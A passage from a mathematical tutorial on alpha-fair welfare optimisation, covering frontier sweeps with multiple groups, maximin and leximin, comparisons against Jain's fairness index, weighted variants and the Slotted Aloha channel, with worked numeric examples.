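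Alpha = 1, the Nash solution, can also be placed roughly on the arc. Rachmilevitch compares it with the point that maximises the average of total and minimum utility. When group 1 is better off, that average equals u_1/2 + u_2, so group 2 has twice the weight of group 1. The Nash solution guarantees each group at least half of the most it could get. If the most each could get is 1, neither can end up with more than twice the utility of the other, so the ratio of implied weights is at most 2. The Nash solution therefore lies between the utilitarian point and the point that maximises the average, and in this sense is "more utilitarian than egalitarian".

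This result depends on the groups having the same maximum utility. Suppose the attainable set is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 3). The utilitarian point and the averaged point are both (0, 3), while the Nash solution is (0.5, 1.5). So where alpha = 1 falls between efficiency and equality depends on the units in which we measure each group's utility.

### Three or more groups

With three groups, the sweep can reach a point on the frontier only if its three dots lie on one line, and most points fail this condition. With n groups, the dots line up only if n − 2 equations hold. A smooth frontier has n − 1 dimensions, so these equations normally leave one, and the sweep traces only a curve.

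Take the surface u_1² + 4u_2² + 16u_3² = 1, again with positive utilities. The normal vector is proportional to (u_1, 4u_2, 16u_3), and the condition requires

u_1 : u_2 : u_3 = 1 : t : t², where t = 4^(−1/(1+alpha)).

Every point the sweep reaches therefore satisfies u_2² = u_1 × u_3, which defines a single curve on the surface. As alpha rises from 0, t rises from 1/4 towards 1.

| alpha | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
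|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.873 | 0.218 | 0.055 |
| 1 | 0.577 | 0.289 | 0.144 |
| → infinity | 0.218 | 0.218 | 0.218 |

The sweep misses the point (0.5, 0.3, 0.156), although it lies on the surface and doesn't look extreme. The dots for groups 1 and 2 give an alpha of 1.71, while those for groups 2 and 3 give 1.12, so no single value fits all three groups. With two groups, the sweep misses only points beyond its ends, but with three it can also miss points to one side of its path, whose utilities are between those at the two ends.

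The table also shows that a group's utility can rise and then fall as alpha increases. Group 2 gains until alpha = 1, then loses everything it gained. It is worse off than group 1 and better off than group 3, so moderate concern for equality helps it but strong concern hurts it. This cannot happen with two groups, because one group only loses along the arc while the other only gains.

A similar divide between two groups and more than two appears in an older family of methods, which minimises the groups' combined regret, or shortfall from an ideal outcome. A parameter p controls how much emphasis large individual regrets receive. Freimer and Yu (1976), in *Some New Results on Compromise Solutions for Group Decision Problems*, showed that the solution changes continuously with p under certain conditions, and they proved two monotonicity results for two groups. They also gave an example to show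 that such results are almost impossible to obtain for more than two. Blasco Contreras, Cuchillo Ibáñez and colleagues (1999), in *On the monotonicity of the compromise set in multicriteria problems*, extended the results to more criteria by adding a condition that they consider reasonable in economic applications, where the attainable set is convex with a smooth boundary. Neither paper concerns alpha-fair welfare, but both suggest checking intuitions from two-group diagrams before applying them to three groups.

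The curve also depends on the choice of welfare family. The exponential family, which economists call Kolm-Pollak, is

W_κ(u) = −Σ_i exp(−κ × u_i), for κ > 0.

It too runs from the utilitarian point, as κ falls to 0, to maximin, as κ grows. Its implied weights are proportional to exp(−κ × u_i), so the test becomes

log λ_i = constant − κ × u_i.

Log λ_i must now be linear in u_i rather than in log u_i, so the exchange rate between two groups depends on the difference between their utilities. Under alpha-fair welfare, it depends on their ratio.

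For two groups, both families reach the same policies. The same argument about signs applies, so they cover the same arc and differ only in which parameter value selects which point. For three groups, the two families trace different paths. On the surface above, κ = 2 selects approximately (0.64, 0.31, 0.11), which gives group 2 more than its maximum of 0.289 in the alpha sweep. A planner who sweeps only alpha might take that maximum for a limit of the problem, when it results from the choice of welfare formula.

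### Corners and flat faces

The frontiers in the last two examples are smooth, but stochastic policies in a finite decision process produce a polytope. At a corner of the polytope, the sweep can stay at the same point while alpha changes.

Suppose the planner can mix three policies with utilities (9, 2), (6, 4) and (4, 5). The frontier has two edges. On the first, from (9, 2) to (6, 4), group 1 gives up 3 units for every 2 that group 2 gains, so λ_2/λ_1 = 1.5. On the second, from (6, 4) to (4, 5), group 1 gives up 2 units for every 1 that group 2 gains, so λ_2/λ_1 = 2. The normal vectors at the corner (6, 4) include every direction between the normals of these two edges, so the corner is optimal as long as (u_1/u_2)^alpha is between 1.5 and 2 there.

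- At (9, 2) the ratio of utilities is 4.5. The optimum stays there until 4.5^alpha = 1.5, which happens at alpha = 0.27.
- Between 0.27 and 1, the optimum moves along the first edge, and u_1/u_2 = 1.5^(1/alpha). At alpha = 0.5, for instance, it is (7.2, 3.2).
- At alpha = 1 it arrives at (6, 4), where it stays until 1.5^alpha = 2, at alpha = 1.71.
- Above 1.71 it moves along the second edge towards (4.67, 4.67). It never gets to (4, 5), where group 2 would be the better-off group.

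Maximizing alpha-fair welfare can therefore select a single point within an edge, which linear weights cannot do. With weights of 2 and 3, every point on the first edge ties. An alpha of 0.5 implies weights in the same proportion at its optimum, but selects only the mixture of 40% (9, 2) and 60% (6, 4).

The optimum can stay at one corner for a long stretch of the sweep. Rachmilevitch gives an example in which the frontier includes the corners (1, 0.7) and (0.75, 0.75). The Nash and utilitarian solutions are both at (1, 0.7), and the egalitarian solution is at (0.75, 0.75). On the edge between these corners, λ_2/λ_1 = 5, so the optimum stays at (1, 0.7) until alpha reaches log 5 / log(1/0.7), or about 4.5. A planner who tried alpha = 0, 1, 2 and 4 would get the same policy each time and might conclude that fairness doesn't matter in this problem, even though a more equal policy was available.

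On a smooth frontier, two different values of alpha can select the same point only if every group has the same utility there. This is because each point has only one normal vector up to scale, and the weights implied by both values must be proportional to it. Rachmilevitch proves the special case in which the Nash and utilitarian solutions coincide.

If a flat face of the frontier has normal vector λ, the only point inside it that a given alpha above 0 can select is the one where u_i is proportional to λ_i^(−1/alpha). When all the λ_i are equal, this point has equal utilities, whatever the value of alpha. This explains the result for A and B, since the segment between them has normal vector (1, 1). At alpha = 0, every mixture has a total utility of 11, so they all tie and a solver may return A, B or anything in between. Every alpha above 0 selects the same policy, (5.5, 5.5).

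If the segment is tilted slightly, the optimum moves along it continuously but quickly as alpha rises. With B moved to (1, 9.9), λ_2/λ_1 on the segment is about 1.011, and the utilitarian point is now A, at (10, 1). The optimum stays at A until alpha is about 0.005, then reaches (8.3, 2.7) at alpha = 0.01 and (6.1, 4.9) at alpha = 0.05. If the planner's first two values are 0 and 0.1, the optimum seems to jump from extreme inequality to near-equality because the sweep is too coarse to find the points in between.

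### Real jumps without mixing

When the planner must commit to one policy, the attainable set consists of separate points, so the continuity argument no longer applies. Kim and colleagues warn that small changes in the welfare parameter can sometimes lead to very different policies. The four-policy example shows how this can happen.

At alpha = 0, A and B tie with a total of 11, and they continue to tie at every alpha because they contain the same two numbers in a different order. C overtakes them when

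10^(1−alpha) + 1 = 2 × 4^(1−alpha),

which has its solution near alpha = 0.635. Below this value the sweep selects A or B, and above it C. If the solver had been returning A, group 1's utility drops from 10 to 4 and group 2's rises from 1 to 4 at a single value of alpha. No finer grid will reveal an intermediate policy.

The sweep never selects D. D has higher welfare than C only for alpha below about 0.47 and higher welfare than A only for alpha above about 0.73, so at every alpha at least one of A and C has higher welfare than D. D is Pareto-optimal when mixing is impossible, and its utilities lie between those of A and C, but reaching it requires unequal group weights or another method.

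In a non-convex set, a point can fail the test and still be optimal, as C does at alpha = 1. C's utilities are equal, so its implied weights are equal too, and under equal weights C loses to A and B. C is still selected because it has the highest product, 16. Passing the test still guarantees that a point is optimal, since that half of the proof used only the concavity of welfare. For a short list of policies, the planner can compute the welfare of each one directly.

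Non-convex sets can also arise when the choice isn't limited to a finite list of policies. Li, Motoki and Zhang found that the set of attainable surpluses in the electricity problem can be non-convex even with quadratic utilities. They therefore search over a grid of values for total electricity purchased and solve a convex problem for each one. This search finds the best allocation to within the grid's resolution, but the optimum can still jump across a dent in the frontier as alpha changes.

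### The maximin end of the sweep

As alpha grows, the optima approach a policy that maximises the smallest utility. Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024) study this limit in *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. A weighted average of the utilities is never below the smallest utility, so for any weights that sum to 1, the best attainable weighted average is at least as high as the best attainable minimum. By linear programming duality, the two are equal for some weights. One can therefore find the maximin value by searching for the weights that minimise the best attainable weighted average.

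On the two-group ellipse, the highest weighted average of utilities for weights w_1 and w_2 is √(4w_1² + w_2²). Equal weights give 1.12. The lowest value, 0.89, occurs at weights of 0.2 and 0.8 and equals each group's utility at the maximin point. Under the sweep, the ratio of implied weights is λ_2/λ_1 = 4^(alpha/(1+alpha)), which is 1 at alpha = 0 and 2 at alpha = 1. As alpha grows, the ratio approaches 4, so the implied weights approach 0.2 and 0.8 while the groups' utilities become equal.

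Park, Byeon and colleagues turned this into a learning algorithm that alternates between improving a policy for the current weights and adjusting the weights. They tested it on a simulated junction where more cars arrive from the north and south than from the east and west. Each direction's reward was proportional to the negative of its cars' waiting time. The learned weights averaged 0.43 for north, 0.30 for south, 0.15 for east and 0.12 for west. The worst-off direction had a return of −1455, compared with −2397 under a standard algorithm that weighted all directions equally. The alpha-fair formula would not apply to these negative returns without a change of scale, but their minimum is still well defined.

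The right weights do not always identify the right policy, because all points on a flat face have the same weighted value. In the paper's one-state example with rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1), the maximin weights are one half each. Always taking the first action, or always the second, is optimal for these weights, but only an even mixture of the two achieves the maximin value. The same problem arises for a finite alpha whenever the optimum lies inside a flat face.

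To resolve the tie, Park, Byeon and colleagues add a bonus for randomness, which makes the solution unique but distorts it. With a bonus of size η, the first two actions each have probability 1/(2 + exp(−1/(2η))). For η = 0.1 this is 49.8%, close to the correct 50%. For η = 1 it is 38%, and the inferior third action gets the remaining 23%.

All groups often have equal utility at the maximin point, which the paper calls the equalizer rule. The rule holds only if the frontier contains a point with equal utilities. It fails in one of the paper's test problems, a maze with one item of the first type and three of the second, where each objective counts the collected items of one type. Collecting everything yields (1, 3), which dominates all other outcomes, so the frontier is this single point and every finite alpha selects it.

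Maximin alone does not single out the best outcome. A policy that collects the first type's only item and just one of the second type yields (1, 1), which has the same minimum. This policy is wasteful, but it is weakly Pareto-optimal because nothing can raise the first count above 1. The algorithm of Park, Byeon and colleagues reached (0.96, 2.88), close to the best outcome, although maximin didn't require it to collect so much of the second type.

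The waste comes from zero weights. A weighted average equals the minimum only if all the weight is on groups that have the minimum, so groups above it have a weight of zero. The criterion therefore doesn't change when those groups gain or lose, as long as they stay above the minimum. In the maze the weights are (1, 0). As the earlier result by Qiu and colleagues implies, zero weights guarantee only weak Pareto-optimality. At a finite alpha every weight u_i^(−alpha) is positive, however small, so this waste doesn't occur.

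Maximin's ties are usually broken by comparing the next-smallest utility. This rule is called leximin, although Chen and Hooker call it leximax. Suppose the planner can mix (9, 2), (6, 4) and (4, 4). Maximin ranks every point from (4, 4) to (6, 4) equally, since group 2 has 4 throughout. Leximin then compares the larger utilities and selects (6, 4). Every finite alpha of 1 or more also selects (6, 4).

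A leximin policy is always Pareto-optimal. If another policy dominated it, that policy's utilities, sorted from lowest to highest, would be at least as high in every position and higher in some. The other policy would then be better at the first position where the two sorted lists differed, so the original policy would not be leximin. Chen and Hooker also defend leximin on ethical grounds. Rawls argued that people who did not know their place in society would agree to make the worst-off as well off as possible, and the same reasoning can apply to the second worst-off once the worst-off's position is settled.

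Approximating leximin with a single very large alpha can cause numerical problems. At (9, 2) and alpha = 30, the weight on group 2 is 4.5^30 times the weight on group 1, or about 4 × 10^19. Standard computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so group 1's utility would be lost to rounding in the sum. Chen and Hooker report that fixed weights that reproduce the leximin ranking also vary so much in size that they cause numerical instability. When the transition probabilities and rewards are known, it is safer to find the maximin value with a linear programme that maximises a number c, subject to every group's utility being at least c. Further programmes can then raise the remaining groups one level at a time.

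## Checking the sweep against the efficiency-fairness curve

Every policy that a sweep selects at a finite alpha is Pareto-optimal for the groups. But planners often compare policies by only two numbers, the total utility and a fairness score, and another policy may be better on both than the selected one. With the usual scores and a finite alpha above 0, this can happen when there are three or more groups but not when there are two.

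### Two fairness scores

The simplest score is the minimum utility. Another common one is Jain's index, which Jain, Chiu and Hawe proposed in 1984 for communication networks:

J(u) = (Σ_i u_i)² / (n Σ_i u_i²).

The fairness index equals 1 when all groups have the same utility and 1/n when one of the n groups has everything. If p% of the groups share the total equally and the rest get nothing, the index is p/100. It also equals 1/(1 + v²), where v is the standard deviation of the utilities divided by their mean, so multiplying every utility by the same positive number leaves the index unchanged.

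Unlike the minimum, Jain's index depends on every group's utility, but it can rise when a well-off group loses utility and nobody gains. In the maze from the previous section, collecting everything yields utilities of (1, 3) and an index of 0.8, while leaving two items behind yields (1, 1) and an index of 1. The best attainable pairs of total utility and Jain's index can therefore come from dominated policies, which a sweep at finite alpha never selects.

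### Two groups

Sediq, Gohary and Yanikomeroglu (2012), in *Optimal tradeoff between efficiency and Jain's fairness index in resource allocation*, and Sediq, Gohary and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Tradeoff Between Sum-Rate Efficiency and Jain's Fairness Index in Resource Allocation*, compared alpha-fair policies with the best attainable pairs of total and Jain's index. Bin Sediq's thesis (2013), *Towards Efficient and Fair Radio Resource Allocation Schemes for Interference-Limited Cellular Networks*, gives the proofs and examples in detail. For two users, every alpha-fair optimum with a finite alpha above 0 achieves one of these best pairs. This holds for any attainable set, even a short list of separate policies.

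The proof uses the fact that, with two groups, Jain's index depends only on the ratio of the larger utility to the smaller, and falls as this ratio rises. Suppose u is the alpha-fair optimum and some other vector v is at least as good on both total and index, and strictly better on one. Then the smaller utility in v must exceed the smaller utility in u by some ε. The larger utility can be at most ε lower in v than in u, because the total is no lower. So the change from u to v is at worst a transfer from the better-off group to the worse-off one. Such a transfer raises alpha-fair welfare, so u could not have been optimal. A similar argument works for total and minimum utility.

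The result excludes alpha = 0 because of ties. In the running example, A ties with the even mixture of A and B at alpha = 0, but A has an index of 0.60 and the mixture has an index of 1.

The theorem guarantees that the selected points are on the curve, but the sweep may still skip parts of it. Suppose the planner has to commit to one of the four policies. D has a total of 8.8 and a Jain's index of 0.74, compared with 11 and 0.60 for A and 8 and 1 for C. No other policy matches or beats D on both numbers, so D is on the curve, but no value of alpha selects it. D is also on the curve if we measure fairness by the minimum instead of Jain's index.

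### More than two groups

Bin Sediq's counter-example has four users and two possible allocations.

| Allocation | Total | Jain's index | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = (8, 8, 90, 90) | 196 | 0.59 | 8 |
| y = (7, 14, 27, 86) | 134 | 0.54 | 7 |

At alpha = 2, the planner maximises −Σ 1/u_i, which is −0.272 for x and −0.263 for y. The planner therefore chooses y, although y is worse on all three scores. At this alpha, the second user's increase from 8 to 14 outweighs the third user's fall from 90 to 27. Solving for the crossing points shows that y is optimal for alpha between about 1.8 and 5.9, and x outside that range. A planner who raised alpha from 1 to 2 in the hope of a fairer allocation would lower the total, the index and the minimum.

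To prove that the gap in total utility can be unbounded, Bin Sediq multiplies both vectors by a constant c. The indexes stay the same and the difference in totals becomes 62c. But multiplying by c only changes the units, and y still has 68% of the total of x. A bound on the relative loss would be more informative, though one of the thesis's other examples suggests that no such bound holds for every number of users.

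In that example, four users share five blocks of radio capacity. A block carries 1,000 kilobits per second for the first user, 100 for the second, 10 for the third and 1 for the fourth. Users can divide the time on a block, so the attainable set is convex. At alpha = 1 each user gets an equal share of the blocks, so the rates are (1250, 125, 12.5, 1.25) and the index is 0.31. Bin Sediq finds another allocation with the same index and an 88% higher total. Its rates, calculated from the same inputs, are about (2354, 265, 0, 0). With n users, as each user's rate per block shrinks toward zero relative to the previous user's, the highest total at the same index approaches n/2 times the total at alpha = 1. This factor is 1 for two users, consistent with the theorem, and grows without limit as users are added.

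The allocation with the higher total is probably less fair than the index implies, since two of the four users get nothing. The same problem appears when the total is held at 1,000. The sweep reaches this total at an alpha of about 1.1, with rates of roughly (876, 109, 14, 2) and an index of 0.32. The highest index at that total is 0.49, for rates of about (556, 444, 0, 0). Jain's index rises because the top two users become nearly equal, which outweighs the other two losing their small rates.

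Bin Sediq describes this pattern and also considers a guaranteed minimum rate for every user. In a second example, the rates come from a simulation of a mobile network with two users near the transmitter and two further away. At an index of 0.7, the best total is 33% higher than the sweep's. With a guaranteed minimum of 50 kilobits per second, it is 21% higher. In both cases the gap is largest at intermediate values of alpha and small at either end. These figures are for a single set of channel conditions, so they show that a large gap can occur but not how often.

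The thesis also studies a network with six links and seven users, one of whom needs all six links while each of the others needs only one. If the links have equal capacity, every alpha-fair optimum is on the total-Jain curve, and this holds for any number of links. Bin Sediq then raises the first link's capacity from 1 to 3 and leaves the others at 1. Let t be the rate of the user who needs every link. The Pareto-optimal allocations are

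The entries of (3 − t, 1 − t, 1 − t, 1 − t, 1 − t, 1 − t, t) sum to 8 − 5t.

As the sweep goes from t = 0 to t = 0.5, the total falls from 8 to 5.5 and Jain's index falls from 0.65 to 0.56. The fairest Pareto-optimal allocation by Jain's index is the one at alpha = 0, which gives the seventh user nothing. If fairness is instead measured by the smallest amount any user receives, the fairest is the one at t = 0.5.

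The planner can improve the index further only by wasting capacity. At a total of 7, the highest index is 0.78, for the allocation (2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0). The first user could have 3 without affecting anyone else, so this allocation is dominated. Here the sweep misses most of the total-Jain curve because a planner should reject most of the allocations on it if the groups' utilities are what matters.

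### A three-group case

The ellipsoid u_1² + 4u_2² + 16u_3² = 1 from the previous section gives a cleaner comparison because it has no such waste near the points of interest. At alpha = 1 the sweep reaches (0.577, 0.289, 0.144), with a total of 1.010. Keeping group 3 at 0.144 and maximising the sum of the other two utilities gives (0.730, 0.183, 0.144), with a total of 1.057. The minimum is the same and the total is 4.6% higher, so the sweep's point is not on the total-minimum curve.

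Jain's index is 0.78 for the sweep's choice and 0.63 for the alternative, so neither is better on both total and Jain's index. But another vector, (0.568, 0.330, 0.123), has an index of 0.78 and a total of 1.021. The policy at alpha = 1 is therefore not on either curve, though it falls short of the total-Jain curve by only about 1%, and the vector that does better on that curve has a lower minimum.

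The gap between the sweep and the total-minimum curve depends on alpha.

| alpha | Minimum | Total on the sweep | Best total with the same minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.055 | 1.146 | 1.146 |
| 0.5 | 0.111 | 1.092 | 1.113 |
| 1 | 0.144 | 1.010 | 1.057 |
| 2 | 0.176 | 0.897 | 0.970 |
| 4 | 0.196 | 0.796 | 0.873 |
| → infinity | 0.218 | 0.655 | 0.655 |

A planner who cares about group 2, the middle group, has a reason to stay on the sweep despite this gap. Moving from the sweep's choice at alpha = 1 to the alternative gives group 1, already the best-off, another 0.153 and takes 0.106 from group 2. Neither the total nor the minimum falls. Alpha-fair welfare at alpha = 1 does fall, because it gives group 2 twice the weight of group 1 at the sweep's choice.

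### When a higher alpha raises the total

With two groups and a convex attainable set, the total never rises as alpha increases, because the optimum moves steadily away from the utilitarian point. Many examples in network engineering had suggested that this held in general. Tang, Wang and Low (2006) found the first counter-example in *Counter-intuitive throughput behaviors in networks under end-to-end control*. It also appears in Wang (2005), *A Theoretical Study of Internet Congestion Control*.

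The network has five links and seven flows of data. Links 1 and 2 have a capacity of 10, and links 3, 4 and 5 have a capacity of 1,000. Each link carries one flow that uses no other link. Flow 6 uses links 2 to 5, and flow 7 uses links 1 and 2. If all links are full, the total is

3020 − 3x_6 − x_7,

where x_6 and x_7 are the rates of the two long flows. A unit for flow 6 displaces a unit on each of four links, for a net loss of 3, while a unit for flow 7 displaces two, for a net loss of 1. Solving for the optimum at several values of alpha gives:

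| alpha | Flow 6 | Flow 7 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 3020 |
| 1 | 3.73 | 2.51 | 3006.32 |
| 2 | 3.45 | 3.09 | 3006.55 |
| → infinity | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3006.67 |

The total falls until alpha is about 0.95 and then rises. Flow 7 is the worst-off because it crosses both crowded links. As alpha increases beyond 1, flow 7 gains capacity on link 2 and flow 6 loses it. Because flow 6 shrinks, it frees capacity on the three large links, which the other flows there use. Max-min fairness therefore has both a higher total and a higher minimum than proportional fairness, so the policy at alpha = 1 is off the total-minimum curve even when compared only with other policies on the same sweep.

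The rise after alpha = 1 is only 0.35, or about 0.01% of the total. Wang notes that it cannot exceed half the capacity of a small link in this example, and leaves open whether larger increases are possible in other networks. The example refutes the claim that more fairness always reduces efficiency, but it gives no reason to expect a useful gain.

Wang also gives two cases in which the total cannot rise with alpha. In both, every link carries a flow that uses only that link. The first case has one longer flow, and the second has two longer flows that use the same number of links. These cases cover the earlier examples that had made the general claim look plausible. Wang conjectures that in practice the claim may fail more often than it holds, because real networks have many more flows than bottlenecks.

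### A fairness measure that changes with alpha

Lan and colleagues had already given an account in which alpha-fair policies are always optimal. They derive a class of fairness measures, which includes Jain's index, from axioms such as continuity and homogeneity. As Bin Sediq explains, they also show that alpha-fair welfare combines the total with one of these measures, and that the measure depends on alpha.

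The generalised mean makes the argument short. With p = 1 − alpha, we can write

M_p(u) = m(u) × F_alpha(u), where F_alpha(u) = M_p(u)/m(u)

and m(u) is the arithmetic mean of the utilities. For alpha above 0, F_alpha equals 1 if all utilities are equal and is lower otherwise, and it doesn't change when every utility is multiplied by the same number. Lan and colleagues use a different expression, but it ranks vectors in the same order as F_alpha. If some vector had a higher total than the alpha-fair optimum and at least the same F_alpha, its generalised mean would be higher too, which is impossible. The optimum is therefore always on the curve of total against F_alpha.

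On the ellipsoid, F_1 is the geometric mean divided by the arithmetic mean. It is 0.86 for the sweep's choice at alpha = 1 and 0.76 for the alternative, (0.730, 0.183, 0.144). The alternative has a higher total but is less fair by both F_1 and Jain's index.

Bin Sediq objects that alpha then both sets the emphasis on fairness and changes what counts as fairness. The policies at alpha = 1 and alpha = 2 are optimal on different curves, so a planner who has settled on one fairness measure learns little from knowing that each policy is optimal on some curve. The objection seems right, and one can take it further, because any welfare function measured in units of utility can be split in the same way. The minimum, for instance, is the mean multiplied by the ratio of the minimum to the mean. So this kind of optimality cannot by itself be a reason to choose the alpha-fair family over another.

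Lan and colleagues also propose a welfare function with two parameters. One chooses the fairness measure and the other sets its weight relative to the total, which would let a planner fix the measure and vary only the weight. However, Bin Sediq points out that the function is neither concave nor log-concave when alpha exceeds 1, which can make the best policy hard to find.

### Tracing the curve directly

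A planner who has chosen a fairness score can trace its curve without using alpha. The most reliable method is to maximise the total subject to a floor on the score, then repeat with higher floors. If the score is the minimum and the rewards and transition probabilities are known, each floor c requires one linear programme, much like the one that finds the maximin value. Raising c from the minimum at the utilitarian point to the maximin value covers the whole curve.

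Another option is to maximise a weighted combination of the two scores,

(1 − w) × Σ_i u_i + w × min_i u_i,

and sweep w from 0 to 1. If the attainable set is convex, every point on the total-minimum curve is optimal for some w. The reason is that a mixture of two policies has exactly the average of their totals and at least the average of their minimums, so the curve bulges outwards and has no dents. On the ellipsoid, w = 0.68 selects (0.730, 0.183, 0.144). This family gives all groups the same weight and adds extra weight only for the worst-off, which is why it leaves group 2 with so little.

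Sweeping w, like sweeping linear weights, cannot single out points inside the straight pieces of the curve. In the earlier example, where the planner can mix (9, 2), (6, 4) and (4, 5), the optimum is (9, 2) for w below 1/3, (6, 4) for w between 1/3 and 1/2, and (4.67, 4.67) for w above 1/2. Points in between are optimal only at the two switching values, where they tie with the corners. A floor can single them out. For example, requiring a minimum of 3 selects (7.5, 3), the only policy with the highest total under that constraint.

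Floors also work when the attainable set isn't convex, although the computation may be harder. If the planner must choose just one of the four policies, a floor of 1.5 on the minimum selects D. No value of w selects D, because its total is well below that of the mixture of A and C with the same minimum.

For Jain's index, a weighted sum with the total is a poor choice. Bin Sediq proves that if a fairness score is unaffected by the scale of the utilities, adding it to the total produces a concave function only when the score is constant. The minimum avoids this difficulty because it doubles when all utilities double. A floor on Jain's index is much easier to handle. Requiring J(u) ≥ J_0 is equivalent to

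√(n × J_0) × √(Σ_i u_i²) ≤ Σ_i u_i

for non-negative utilities. *A Parametric, Second-Order Cone Representable Model of Fairness for Decision-Making Problems* uses this form, which is a single second-order cone constraint, a type that standard convex solvers accept. It keeps a convex problem convex as long as the utilities are linear in the decision variables. The best total can never rise as J_0 increases, since a higher floor only removes options. The planner can therefore search for an acceptable compromise by repeatedly halving the range of floors.

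Bin Sediq also gives a one-parameter family that traces the total-Jain curve under certain conditions. The planner maximises

2β × Σ_i u_i − Σ_i u_i²

for different values of β ≥ 0. The attainable set has to be convex and contain a vector in which every group has the same utility, with no attainable vector giving any group less than that amount. The family works because, at a fixed total, a higher Jain's index means a smaller sum of squares. Minimising that sum is the same as minimising the alpha-fair formula at alpha = −1, as *On the Aloha throughput-fairness tradeoff* observes.

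The weights implied by this family are proportional to β − u_i. A group whose utility reaches β has a weight of zero, and above that level its weight would be negative. This causes the waste in the six-link network. At a total of 7, β is 2 and the planner stops the first user at a rate of 2, even though that user could have a rate of 3 without making anyone else worse off.

After using a floor on Jain's index, a planner can test for such waste by maximising total utility, requiring only that no group get less than it does under the current policy. If the total rises, the current policy was dominated, and the planner has to decide whether its higher index is worth the lost utility.

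## Adding group weights and setting the units of utility

A sweep of alpha treats all groups alike, so it misses policies such as D in the running example, which favours group 1. The most direct remedy is to give each group a positive weight w_i and maximise

Σ_i w_i × u_i^(1−alpha) / (1−alpha),

or Σ_i w_i log u_i at alpha = 1. The optimum is still Pareto-optimal at every finite alpha, because welfare still rises whenever any group gains. With suitable weights, a planner can select any policy on a convex frontier and many policies on a frontier with dents. However, the units of utility also act as weights, so a planner may be favouring some groups without meaning to.

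### Any point on a convex frontier

A small gain for group i now raises welfare at the rate w_i × u_i^(−alpha). As in the unweighted case, a point u is optimal on a convex set exactly when these rates form a normal vector λ at u. The planner can therefore choose a frontier point with positive utilities, choose any alpha, and solve for the weights:

w_i = λ_i × u_i^alpha.

Only the ratios of the weights matter, which leaves n − 1 free weights for a frontier of n − 1 dimensions. On the ellipsoid u_1² + 4u_2² + 16u_3² = 1, the unweighted sweep missed the point (0.5, 0.3, 0.156). Its normal vector is proportional to (0.5, 1.2, 2.5), so each row of this table selects it:

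| alpha | Weight of group 1 | Weight of group 2 | Weight of group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.119 | 0.286 | 0.595 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.360 | 0.390 |
| 2 | 0.425 | 0.367 | 0.207 |

At alpha = 0, the largest weight is on group 3, the worst-off. At alpha = 2, it is on group 1, the best-off, because that alpha already gives the worse-off groups more priority than this policy does. The weights can therefore be interpreted only after the planner has fixed alpha.

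When the planner can choose the group weights freely, varying alpha adds almost nothing to what the planner can reach. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) states that positive linear weights are enough to reach every properly efficient point on a convex frontier. "Properly" excludes points where one group could gain an unlimited amount per unit that another loses, such as the point (1, 0) on the quarter disc.

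The one thing a positive alpha adds is that it breaks the ties that linear weights leave on flat parts of the frontier. On the segment between A and B, the optimum satisfies u_1/u_2 = (w_1/w_2)^(1/alpha) until it reaches an end of the segment. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give:

| alpha | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 9.19 | 1.81 |
| 1 | 6.60 | 4.40 |
| 4 | 5.78 | 5.22 |
| → infinity | 5.50 | 5.50 |

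Fixed weights therefore lose their effect as alpha grows. To reach A at alpha = 4, the planner would have to weight group 1 at least 10,000 times as heavily as group 2. Alpha = 1 is more convenient here, because group 1 gets 11 × w_1 and evenly spaced weights produce evenly spaced policies. Even so, covering a frontier this way takes a lot of computation when there are many groups. For eight groups, trying ten values for each of the seven free weights would require ten million optimisations.

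### Straightening a dent

When the attainable set isn't convex, alpha does affect which policies the weights can reach. Define new coordinates

z_i = u_i^(1−alpha) / (1−alpha).

In the new coordinates z_i, weighted alpha-fair welfare is the linear sum Σ_i w_i × z_i, so it can select exactly the policies that linear weights would select there. The change of coordinates can turn a dent in the Pareto frontier into a straight line or a bulge.

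For two groups, let s be the amount that group 2 loses per unit that group 1 gains. On a frontier that bulges outwards, s rises as u_1 rises, and in a dent it falls. In the new coordinates, the slope is

s × (u_1/u_2)^alpha.

The ratio u_1/u_2 always rises with u_1, so a large enough alpha may offset the fall in s. If the product rises along the whole frontier, the frontier bulges outwards in the new coordinates, and every point on it with positive utilities is optimal for some weights.

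Raising alpha never makes a reachable policy unreachable. If weights w_i select u at one alpha, then weights w_i × u_i^δ select it when alpha is higher by δ. Each new coordinate is an increasing, concave function of the old one, so the function's tangent at u never lies below the function. The new weights cancel the slopes of these tangents, so any policy with higher welfare than u at the new alpha would also have had higher welfare than u at the old one. Neussel and Stein (2026), in *On supportedness-promoting image space transformations in multiobjective optimization*, prove the general version for costs that a planner wants to minimise. A smooth transformation that preserves efficiency keeps every supported point supported in every problem exactly when it applies an increasing convex function to each cost. For utilities, the functions are concave instead.

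### Two devices sharing a channel

Slotted Aloha, a simple protocol for sharing a radio channel, has a frontier that is dented along its whole length. In each time slot, device 1 transmits with probability p_1 and device 2 with probability p_2, independently of each other. A transmission succeeds only if the other device is silent, so the success rates are

u_1 = p_1 × (1 − p_2) and u_2 = p_2 × (1 − p_1).

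According to *On the Aloha throughput-fairness tradeoff*, the Pareto-optimal rates are those for which the two probabilities sum to 1. If p_1 = p, the rates are (p², (1 − p)²), and the frontier is the curve √u_1 + √u_2 = 1. At p = 1/2, each device succeeds in a quarter of the slots, and the other half are silent or have a collision. Two devices taking turns would each get half of the slots, but Aloha doesn't require them to coordinate.

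With equal weights and alpha below 1, the planner maximises

p^(2−2×alpha) + (1 − p)^(2−2×alpha).

If alpha is below 1/2, the exponent is above 1, so the sum is convex in p and largest at an end point, (1, 0) or (0, 1). If alpha is between 1/2 and 1, the exponent is below 1, so the sum is concave and largest at p = 1/2, where the optimum stays for every higher alpha. At alpha = 1/2, the sum is always 1 and all points tie. Apart from this tie, the unweighted sweep therefore selects only one device's monopoly when alpha is below 1/2 and (1/4, 1/4) when it is above.

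Now let the weights be w and 1 − w, and set alpha = 1. The planner maximises

2w log p + 2(1 − w) log(1 − p),

which is largest at p = w. Weighted Nash welfare therefore selects (w², (1 − w)²), and varying w between 0 and 1 covers the whole frontier except its two end points. A weight of 0.7 on device 1, for example, gives rates of 0.49 and 0.09.

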